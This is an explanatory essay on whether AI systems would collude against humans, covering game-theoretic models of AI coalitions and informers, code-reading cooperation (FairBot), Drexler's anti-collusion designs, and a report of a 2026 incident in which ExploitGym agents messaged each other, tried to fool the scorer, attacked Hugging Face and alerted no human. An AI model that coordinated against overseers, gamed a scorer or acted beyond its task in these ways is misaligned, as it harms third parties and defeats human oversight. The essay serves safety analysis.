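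Ruthenis illustrates this with a story about a tribe whose land two industrial nations want. The nations are old enemies, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one trap the other. But the nations deal with each other far more often than with the tribe. The favoured nation hints at the offer to gain an advantage in other negotiations, its enemy works out the plan and makes a better offer, and together they cheat the tribe. Humans would be in the tribe's position. They might offer an AI a small reward for good behaviour while other AIs were discussing with it how to divide the galaxy. The AIs would also have no reason to include humans in their agreement, since that would leave less for the AIs.

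In the comments on the essay, a reader objects that European colonisers mostly raced and fought each other, and that a tribe's choice of ally could matter a great deal. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis replies by asking how often such clever schemes left the colonised better off.

Rival powers have sometimes cooperated at the expense of weaker ones, and sometimes their rivalry has helped the weaker side. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen countries, none of them African, agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa. But Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought rifles from competing European powers, and in 1896 his army defeated Italy at Adwa. People might lack one advantage Menelik had, because a rifle works for whoever holds it, while people who used one AI against another would have to rely on that AI's honesty.

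Another reader doubts that AI systems would get the chance to plot. Engineers often build software services that handle each request with no memory of earlier ones. An AI that worked this way might assess a hospital patient and, milliseconds later, the strength of a building, with no information about who had asked or whether anyone was watching. This would make a conspiracy much harder, but AI is only sometimes used this way. Companies also run agents that work for hours, keep notes and exchange messages with other agents.

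### Reasons to break ranks

AI systems with different goals would become rivals as soon as humans were out of the way, if not before. Each would have to consider whether its partners would turn on it after the victory. But rivals can cooperate long enough to win, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Germany before becoming adversaries soon after 1945.

A bigger danger for the plotters is that any of them could report the rest. An informer might get a reward and would no longer have to share the world with the others. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces a man with six bullets. The mob could easily overpower him but will fail if its members can't coordinate, since nobody wants to go first. Goldstein suggests making coordination harder by building AI systems with very different designs and giving each a strong national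 identity.

Some AIs may not want to join an alliance against humans. One reply to Ruthenis argues that AIs which care at least partly about humans would naturally form an alliance centred on people. AIs with quite different goals might then form an opposing alliance, but humans wouldn't face every AI at once. Ruthenis concedes that this is a stronger argument than the one the essay set out to refute. The argument depends on how many systems are at least partly loyal to humans and how capable they are. If developers all used similar training methods with the same hidden flaw, there might be very few loyal systems.

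Evolutionary theory supports both answers. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies will copy the most successful systems and drop the others, so traits that help a system spread will become common even if nobody wants them. He expects one of these traits to be selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system has selfish intentions. Selfishness might make AIs unreliable allies, but selfish animals still cooperate when they can expect the favour back, and Hendrycks thinks advanced AIs would have much more to offer each other than humans could offer them.

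He also expects AIs to favour their own kind, as animals favour relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton found that selection favours helping a relative when

rB > C,

where r is how closely the two are related, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper. Identical copies of a model have an r of 1, so selection would favour any help that did more good than it cost. For two models with nothing in common, r is close to zero, and the rule gives them no reason to make sacrifices for each other. The argument from kinship is therefore much better at explaining loyalty among copies than an alliance between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2.

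### Rival AIs as police

If AIs have reasons to betray each other, people might be able to use them to police each other, as the science-fiction writer David Brin has proposed for years. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) complains that nearly everyone pictures AI as a corporation's slave, an ever-expanding blob or a single all-powerful machine, and he thinks all three lead to disaster. His WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* instead proposes many separate AI individuals of roughly equal strength, which would compete and report each other's misdeeds. Each would have a registered name and a physical home for a core part of its software, so that others could hold it responsible for what it did. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has similarly suggested that well-behaved AI systems would stop badly behaved ones.

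Hendrycks points out that in many animal groups the strongest male does as he likes, but people with weapons can band together against a bully, which makes tyranny harder to maintain. He hopes that AIs, with human help, could form a similar alliance against any system that tried to seize power. This would fail if one AI were stronger than all the rest combined. The alliance would also be dangerous, because AIs that had learned to join forces against a rogue AI could do the same against people. Hendrycks still thinks a group of AIs with different goals might be less risky than a single powerful one.

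Brin's condition that the AIs be separate individuals is hard to meet. A company can run hundreds of thousands of copies of its best model, and it may be tempted to use some of them to monitor the others because they are the most capable monitors it has. Copies that share a goal would lack the rivalry that is supposed to make this arrangement safe. A monitor from another company would be more independent, but the first company might not want to show a competitor how its systems work.

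### A small game

A simple calculation shows how the reasons for joining and reporting compare. The numbers are invented. Suppose two AIs are considering a joint takeover that would succeed with probability 0.6, after which each would get half of everything. Each doubts the other, and thinks its partner will keep its word with probability q. If the attempt fails or the partner cheats, the AI gets nothing. It could instead report the plan to humans, who offer 0.05 of everything as a reward. Joining is then worth

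0.6 × 0.5 × q = 0.3q

on average, and reporting is worth 0.05. Joining pays only if 0.3q is more than 0.05, so q has to be above about 0.17. On these numbers an AI should join even if it expects its partner to cheat four times out of five, because half of everything is so much more than the reward.

A penalty makes joining less attractive. If the AI loses an amount c whenever it joins and doesn't get its half, joining pays only if

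q > (0.05 + c) / (0.3 + 0.6c).

With c at 0.1, the partner has to be 42 per cent reliable instead of 17. Other changes have similar effects.

| Change to the game | How reliable the partner must be for joining to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The AI loses 0.1 if it joins and gets nothing | 42% |
| Humans offer 0.15 | 50% |
| Humans offer 0.3 | Joining never pays |
| Four times the resources are worth only twice as much | 53% |
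| The AI thinks humans will pay only half the time | 8% |
| Ten AIs have to cooperate and share equally | 98% each |

The fifth row describes an AI for which resources have diminishing value. It values a share x at √x, so half of everything is worth only about three times as much to it as a twentieth. The reward needed to win over an informer depends heavily on what the informer wants. An AI that wanted a fixed amount, and could get all of it from the human reward, would always report, while one that wanted as much as possible would be much harder to satisfy.

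The last row shows why large conspiracies are fragile. Each of the ten AIs would get only a tenth of the prize, and a single traitor could ruin the plan. With twelve members, joining would never be worth more than the reward. The calculation leaves out that a larger coalition would be more likely to succeed, but that probability can't rise above 1, while each member's share keeps shrinking as the coalition grows.

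The game also leaves out a third choice, doing nothing. An AI that trusted neither other AIs nor humans might keep quiet. That would satisfy the weak form of the unity assumption, which requires only that AIs that don't join a takeover don't interfere with it.

### Why not make a deal with humans?

It isn't clear why neither AI in the AI 2027 bargain goes to a human group instead. Humans would need only one informer, and they could make their offer openly. A plotting AI would have to pass messages to its accomplices under human supervision. AIs could probably find a way to do this, but they can also talk to people well, so communication doesn't obviously make it easier for them to deal with each other than with humans.

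Humans may even be easier to trust than an AI conspirator, because they have courts, property laws and a long record of paying their debts. A conspirator is breaking the law and lying to its supervisors, which gives its partners reason to doubt its promises. Successful revolutionaries often turn on each other once the old laws no longer restrain them. In 1794 the leaders of the French Revolution had Danton executed, and Robespierre was executed less than four months later.

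However, humans seem unlikely to offer an AI a large share of all future resources, and giving one away would be a serious loss. They could also fail to offer anything, even if an offer would save them. Governments often neglect sensible precautions, while superintelligent AIs might be competent enough not to miss a useful deal. But a few people with enough money could pay an AI with modest wants on their own.

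An informer also has to convince people that it is telling the truth. If two superintelligences accused each other of plotting, and each presented a technical plan that it said would keep humans in control, people might not know which to believe. Some evidence would be easy to understand, such as a record of an AI copying itself to an outside computer. A careful plotter would avoid leaving such evidence and choose a scheme that was hard to explain, though this would rule out many simpler schemes. Deals with informers therefore look most promising while AI systems are still close enough to human ability for people to check their reports.

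AI systems plotting a takeover might not have to rely on promises to each other. They could try to ensure that each could still hurt the others afterward. Humans could do something similar for an AI that informed on the others. A private individual could give it bitcoin, but giving it lasting legal rights, or the power to punish humans who broke their word, would almost certainly require a government.

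### Can humans make a promise that an AI would believe?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib consider what a government could do. They begin with current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. An owner whose AI shares only 40 per cent of the owner's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI has a reason to resist, and the police and the army would side with the owner. They model this as a game between humans and AIs in which each side can either attack the other or leave it alone.

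| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help much, because they already expect humans to switch them off. A penalty like the one in the small game would deter only an AI that had something to lose.

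Humans might instead promise not to delete AIs, while still making them work. Suppose this raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it only 1,000, and humans still prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this would fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, because they couldn't give the AI the 1,000 it needed and still keep 3,000 for themselves. The promise is also hard to believe, because every benefit to the AI is a loss to humans. They would gain more by breaking their word as the AI's work became more valuable.

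Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, as corporations already can. A treaty in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, since the victim couldn't go to court afterwards. Small trades, such as an AI selling a cancer treatment for computing time, would give both sides a reason to keep trading. If enough future trade is at stake, each side gains more from peace than from victory. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, but it would no longer want to attack a peaceful partner.

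Giving AIs rights works only while the AI has something to fear from a war and something to gain from people. A very powerful AI might have neither, or it might want the energy that humans need to live. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep secrets, because these could quickly upset the balance of power. An AI with property could still save up for an attack. Salib and Goldstein answer that it would attack anyway without rights, so rights could at worst delay a conflict that might then be more destructive. This assumes that current law will probably lead to conflict. Anyone who expects ordinary controls to work would see the AI's savings as a new risk.

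The model treats all AIs as a single player, partly because the first very capable system might discourage investment in others. It therefore assumes that AIs would unite, which is the point in dispute. But its proposal would also help humans divide a coalition of AIs. An AI could more easily believe a human offer to reward it for reporting a plot if it could own the reward and defend it in court.

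### Why bargaining could still fail

Goldstein examines the same problem with a standard model of war. Two sides dispute a stock of resources, and a war would destroy a fraction d of it. A side that wins with probability p can expect p(1 − d) of the stock from fighting. If each side has an even chance and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. Both sides would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent, so two rational enemies ought to settle.

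The two sides may fail to settle if they disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects to get 56 per cent of the resources from war, and no division can give that much to both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. It is hard to predict how an AI would fight from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff.

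A shift in power causes a different problem. Suppose AIs have a 30 per cent chance of winning now but will have a 70 per cent chance in five years. If humans fight today, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent. If they wait, the AIs will be able to demand at least 56 per cent, leaving humans with 44 per cent at most. The AIs might promise not to use their new strength, but nothing would force them to keep that promise. Humans would then have a reason to attack early, and AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of an early attack to prevent a shift in power. Some agreements would themselves shift power. For example, an AI that accepted a reliable off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

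Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect boundaries that both can recognise, such as a river or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. They may spare each other's civilians because each side has civilians to protect. AIs might have no civilians or territory of their own, and many of their data centres could be in human cities. Goldstein suggests making the two sides somewhat more symmetrical, perhaps by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica.

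AIs wouldn't need a government to fight humans. Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes, then pooling money and protecting each other, or fighting as guerrillas with little coordination. But most of the obstacles to a deal between AIs and humans would also affect deals between AIs. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could disagree about which of them would win a war, and the one improving faster couldn't guarantee that it would still honour the deal next year. They could agree more easily with each other than with humans only if they could check or bind each other in ways that people can't.

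## Could AI systems make agreements they can trust?

People who make a deal can't see each other's intentions directly, so they rely on contracts, courts and reputations. But a program's code determines what it will do, and another program could in principle read that code before agreeing to a deal. Game theorists have studied this possibility since the 1980s and found that, in theory, two programs that read each other's code could keep a bargain that ordinary rational players would break.

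### Two conspirators

Suppose two AIs have planned a takeover, and each can either keep quiet or report the plan to humans. In the earlier game between two plotters, an AI that fully trusted its partner would usually have joined. Trust isn't enough if humans pay a lone informer more than its share of the plot is worth. The payoffs might then look like this:

| | Second AI keeps quiet | Second AI reports |
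|---|---|---|
| First AI keeps quiet | 3 each | First 0, second 5 |
| First AI reports | First 5, second 0 | 1 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the AIs play only once, so neither can punish a betrayal later. Both report and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both kept quiet. Game theorists would call keeping quiet "cooperating" and reporting "defecting". Humans aren't players this time, and they benefit when the AIs fail to cooperate.

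### A program that trusts only its copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program to make the choice. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. One possible program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the same program in the 1980s.

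Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs like this can make almost any outcome stable, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the table, that minimum is 1. The two AIs could therefore agree that the first always cooperates while the second defects half the time, which gives the first 1.5 on average and the second 4. They would still have to choose which bargain to make, although reading each other's code would let them keep it.

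The program that cooperates only with its copy is also fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues solved this problem with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

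Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the problem looks circular. If each simulated the other to find out, each simulation would contain another, without end. Their cooperation instead follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P.

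The argument for two FairBots has five steps:

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates. So if P has a proof, P is true.
4. The proof system can establish step 3 from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

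Löb's argument for step 4 uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then P is true." Suppose L has a proof. The system can then also prove that L has a proof, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. We already know that a proof of P would make P true. So if L has a proof, P is true. This is L itself, so we have proved L. L therefore has a proof, and P follows.

Unlike the program that compares texts, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. An AI that followed the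 same rule would keep its agreements with partners who could predict its behaviour, but would exploit anyone who trusted it blindly.

Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. Two FairBots cooperate, but two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect both end up defecting, even though their rule sounds friendlier. This follows from a proof by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs of this kind also swaps them in the outcome. When one of the friendlier-sounding programs meets FairBot, that program cooperates and FairBot defects.

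### What the proofs take for granted

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each program has to receive the other's true source code and may need an impractical amount of time to search for proofs. Both players also have to know the rules and payoffs, and know that the other knows them. The results are for two players, and Barasz and colleagues do not settle how three programs would agree on dividing a prize.

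Later work relaxed some of these conditions. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can search only proofs of limited length. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* extends Tennenholtz's general result to players who lose some of their payoff for each step of computation.

Programs can also cooperate without proofs. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program always cooperates, and the ones before it copy that choice. A player who always defected against this program would get 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.2 on average,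 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program receives a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. One program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches some threshold, such as 80 per cent. This program is easier to cheat than FairBot is, because its real opponent may be one that it couldn't prove would cooperate. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs with more information about each other cooperated more.

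They also proved that such knowledge is useless if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. The program then gives the opponent no reliable information about what the player will do, so the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the table above, both AIs would report.

### From programs to neural networks

Real AI systems could easily be in that position. An AI might send another AI a file of weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds, but run on different ones, in which case the file would prove nothing about the sender.

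Technology could partly solve this trust problem. Some data-centre chips can already sign a report of the software they are running. Cryptographers can also prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights, though for a large model this takes far more computation than producing the answer. But an AI could pass either check and then switch to other weights an hour later, or a different copy of it could report the plot. The AIs would also depend on hardware owned by the people they were plotting against.

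Even the right weights would be hard to use, because a large network consists of billions or trillions of numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction such as "keep quiet if your partner does". Sceptics compare two AIs that exchange weights to two people who exchange brain scans before signing a contract. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a network, but nobody can prove how a large one would behave in a conspiracy. If AIs learned to prove this, people might be able to check the AIs with the same methods, unless the results were too complicated for people to follow.

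An AI could instead run a copy of its partner's weights and watch how the copy behaves, as Oesterheld's program does. It would then face the same problem as human testers, because the copy might recognise the test and behave well only during the test. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter cheating only if a program can't tell tests from real situations.

Two AIs could write a short program that both could understand and have it carry out part of the deal, so that neither would need to read the other's weights. This is close to what Tennenholtz had in mind, since his examples include the simple programs that place eBay bids on people's behalf. People already use programs on blockchains to hold money and release it under agreed conditions. Such a program could make sure that an AI paid its partner, but it couldn't stop the partner from telling a human about the plot.

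### Copies and near-copies

Tennenholtz's comparison of program texts is easy to apply to neural networks. A computer can check within minutes whether two files of weights are identical, and nobody has to interpret the weights. As with program texts, any difference makes the check fail, and even slight retraining changes the file.

Identical weights also don't guarantee identical goals. A model's goals depend on its instructions and on the documents it reads during a task. One copy might negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller. If two copies share the goal of getting as many theorems proven as possible, no matter who proves them, they have no dilemma, because any outcome is as good for one as for the other. But if each copy's goal is for its own task to succeed, they may have good reasons to cheat each other.

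Some theorists think copies should cooperate even then. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Howard compared them to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. If both players must make the same choice, the only possible results are 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, so each should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Critics answer that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other does.

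The argument can be extended to near-copies. Suppose the other AI makes the same choice with probability s, and an AI treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Keeping quiet is then worth 3s on average, and reporting is worth s + 5(1 − s). Keeping quiet is better if

s > 5/7,

or about 71 per cent. An AI that considered only the effects of its own choice would report even if s were 100 per cent. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) develops the idea that players should sometimes cooperate with opponents who are similar to them but not exact copies. Real copies may be less alike in practice than their weights suggest, since language models usually choose their words partly at random, and humans might have offered only one of the copies a reward.

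Kokotajlo once asked what would happen if AI consisted of billions of copies of a scan of von Neumann's brain, working all over the world, and the copies decided that they should be in charge. His opponent in the debate doubted that they would decide anything together, arguing that it is difficult to cooperate even with a near-copy and that most of the copies would side with the people who had created or worked with them. The example suggests that a shared origin isn't enough for a conspiracy if the copies have formed separate loyalties.

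### Merging goals

AIs might also replace themselves with a successor that they built together. Consensus-1 in AI 2027 is a system of this kind. The idea is simplest if each AI has a utility function, meaning a formula that gives every possible outcome a score. The successor could then maximise

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the two AIs' scores and w is the weight they agree to give the first.

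A common objection is that neural networks don't seem to contain any such formula. The computer engineer Wei Dai answers that AIs which improve themselves will probably end up with an explicit statement of their values, because it would protect them from manipulation and from gradual changes in what they want. It would also make deals easier. He argues that even without one, AIs could negotiate the values of a successor and build it together. He thinks the nearest human equivalent may be raising children together, but expects merging to be much easier for AIs and to take far fewer resources. He considers it bad news that merging should be easiest for AIs with simple goals.

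Adding the two AIs' scores together is risky because one AI's goal could get nothing. Suppose each AI's score is the share of all resources that goes to its own goal. If w, the weight on the first AI's score, is 0.51, the successor gets its highest score by giving everything to the first AI's goal. Two such AIs would do better to fix the shares in advance. If each AI instead valued a share at its square root, the same weight would give the first AI's goal 52 per cent.

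Merging would also create new opportunities to cheat. Each AI would have to check that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the successor or kept an old copy of itself. They could reduce the risk by handing over control gradually. But they would also need to know how to build an AI with exactly the goals they had agreed on. Human developers can't yet do this reliably, which is one reason a rogue AI might exist. Merging is therefore a more plausible threat from AIs that have solved this problem than from ones only slightly better than people at AI research.

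### Repetition, reputation and hostages

AIs could also use the methods people rely on because they can't read each other's minds. The simplest is to keep dealing with the same partner. Suppose each round of the game leads to another with probability δ, and any betrayal makes both players defect from then on. Staying loyal is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, while betraying now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying loyal is the better choice if δ is at least one half.

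Repeated dealings support trust well in trade but badly in a takeover, because the winners may not need each other afterwards. If both AIs know which round is the last, each will expect the other to cheat in it. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start.

Reputation might matter more to an AI than to a person. If one instance of a model cheated, others might stop trusting every copy of it, so the model would have more to lose. But conspirators can't publicize their loyalty in earlier conspiracies, and a model's record is weak evidence of how it will behave after its developers retrain it.

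People have also given hostages to back their promises. In 1526 King Francis I of France, a prisoner of Emperor Charles V, won his freedom by signing a treaty and handing over two of his sons. He broke the treaty within months, and the boys spent more than four years in captivity. An AI could give its partner control over something it valued, such as its power supply. In the table, losing anything worth more than 2 would outweigh the gain from reporting a loyal partner. A copy of the AI would be a poor hostage if it had other copies elsewhere.

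None of these methods is special to AIs, and a human government could use them in its own dealings with AIs.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2019) asked instead what would make agreements between AIs fail. *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that people could safely get answers from superintelligent systems they didn't trust, if they made it hard for those systems to collude to deceive them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay that adapts and updates the argument, lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

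| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | How developers could arrange this |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Have several systems propose answers |
| A plot that survives some defections | A plot that one defector can ruin | Add critics, any of which can expose a false answer |
| Similar systems | Systems with different histories and opposing aims | Have some systems look for faults in others' work |
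| Free communication | Few, restricted channels | Connect only the parts that need to share information |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | Use fixed models that remember nothing between problems |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Tell each system only what its task requires |

Drexler thinks developers have good reasons to do most of this anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers. But the critics have to be different from each other. If each of 20 critics has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a false answer, the chance that none does is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. If all 20 are copies that behave identically, that chance is 90 per cent.

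Yudkowsky, who helped write the FairBot paper, doubts that any such arrangement would work on superintelligences. If twenty AIs far more intelligent than people would all gain by cooperating, he expects them to find a way, even if nobody can say in advance how. Each could simulate a range of AIs it might be dealing with, and cooperate if enough of them would cooperate in return. The threshold program that Duclaux and colleagues describe works on a similar principle. Yudkowsky thinks humans couldn't join this agreement because they can't predict the AIs well enough. If humans could predict them that well, he adds, they could make a deal with a single AI and wouldn't need AIs to watch each other.

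Drexler answers that ruling out a promising approach would take something like a theorem. He claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so an example of a different arrangement failing doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep weaker AI systems from cooperating, but asks how those systems could stop stronger ones that someone else built a few months later. Drexler would use the weaker systems to design and test defences before the stronger ones arrived.

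Building two AIs with exactly opposite goals could prevent a deal, since anything good for one would be equally bad for the other. Yudkowsky grants that this might work in principle but doubts that anyone could do it with today's neural networks. Goals that are merely different wouldn't be enough. An AI whose goal is to make steel and one whose goal is to prove theorems would both prefer an even chance of controlling the universe to being switched off by humans.

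A more practical objection is that the industry hasn't developed as Drexler hoped. A few companies each run huge numbers of copies of one general model, the models learn from much of the same text, and many can use the internet. Most of these conditions are in the left-hand column of the table. Drexler suggests treating any number of copies as a single source, and restarting a system many times from a saved state to see how it behaves when the situation changes slightly, a kind of investigation no human conspirator has ever faced. But this takes effort and money, and developers may not bother unless they already worry about collusion.

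The work on FairBot suggests that some of Drexler's precautions matter more than others. Systems that meet once, remember nothing and can't talk to each other can't rely on repeated dealings or reputation. But two FairBots can cooperate without either, because each needs only to know how the other works. Duclaux and colleagues therefore recommend attention to how much AI systems can find out about each other. Developers can keep one company's weights secret from another company's model, but two copies of the same model already have much in common, and each may be able to predict the other by asking what it would do itself.

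## How have groups of AI agents behaved so far?

The largest known case of AI agents working together without permission involved mostly copies of one model. Copies may reason alike even when they have different tasks, and agents that share a task have no reason to disagree about it. Different models may also help each other because their goals happen to be compatible. The bargain in AI 2027 is harder to reach because Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are different models with opposed goals. Only experiments with such models directly test whether they would make this kind of bargain.

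### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

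OpenAI published its own account in August and let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

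Most of the agents that joined in had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The main message board began on 8 July with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how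 the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when most joined. They had an AI label the reasons for joining that each agent gave in its private reasoning, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
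| To get login details or equipment that agents could share | 66 |
| To see what they might find | 44 |
| Another agent had given them the job | 25 |
| To restart the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully, but it is clear from them that nearly every agent expected the attack to help with its own task. The agents also had nothing to divide afterwards, because a trick that fooled the scorer for one agent would work for all of them. Each new member therefore helped the others, whereas in the earlier game between plotters each new member reduced everyone else's share of the prize.

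### Did the agents make sacrifices for each other?

Some agents took risks that could not benefit them. To learn how the scorer worked, an agent could leave behind a small program that would send a report to the message board once scoring began. By then the agent would have stopped running, and a fault in the program might make the agent fail its task. Other agents looked for those that had nearly used up their computing allowance and pressed them to volunteer.

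One recruit still had a very large allowance left and worried about giving up its chance of success. It agreed to help after concluding that this chance might already be close to zero because, like many others, it had seen a calculated flag and believed this disqualified it. It had almost nothing to lose by helping, so under Hamilton's rule, helping could make sense even if it had little in common with the other agents. The sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of loyalty among copies than they first appear.

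The agent that invented these reporting programs, however, prepared one but deleted it minutes before submitting its work, because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit.

Still, the agents shared discoveries freely. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agent that accepted help from others while steering them away from generally useful work, and they found very few explicit trades. Some agents passed on their notes as their runs were ending. The founder of the main message board gave its research to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger allowance. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this.

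### Who refused?

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took no part in the attack. Most of them weren't active at the time, and few seem to have refused. Of 533 agents that were on the board when the attack got going, more than 90 per cent joined in.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One agent saw that another had uploaded malicious data, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away. A second avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen access. A third wanted to email the owner of some private data and asked the others for permission. Another agent vetoed the email, saying it would manipulate a real person, although that same agent had found the first way into Hugging Face's systems. Most objections had even less effect on what the agents did. One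 agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it".

No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some of these decided that reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no way to contact anyone, though they didn't look for one, and a few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

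This silence is striking because a single report might have stopped the attack. But copies of a model don't decide independently, so the silence of all 700 attackers may be little more than one decision repeated 700 times. This is why Drexler would count any number of copies as a single source. If the attackers had decided independently, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would do so would have been 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about one in 1,100. Nobody had offered the agents a reward for informing, so the incident doesn't show whether such an offer would have divided them.

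### How well did they work together?

The agents developed a division of labour within a day. The newer agent that had inherited the founder's notes sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed part of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

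They also invented rules for sharing equipment. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

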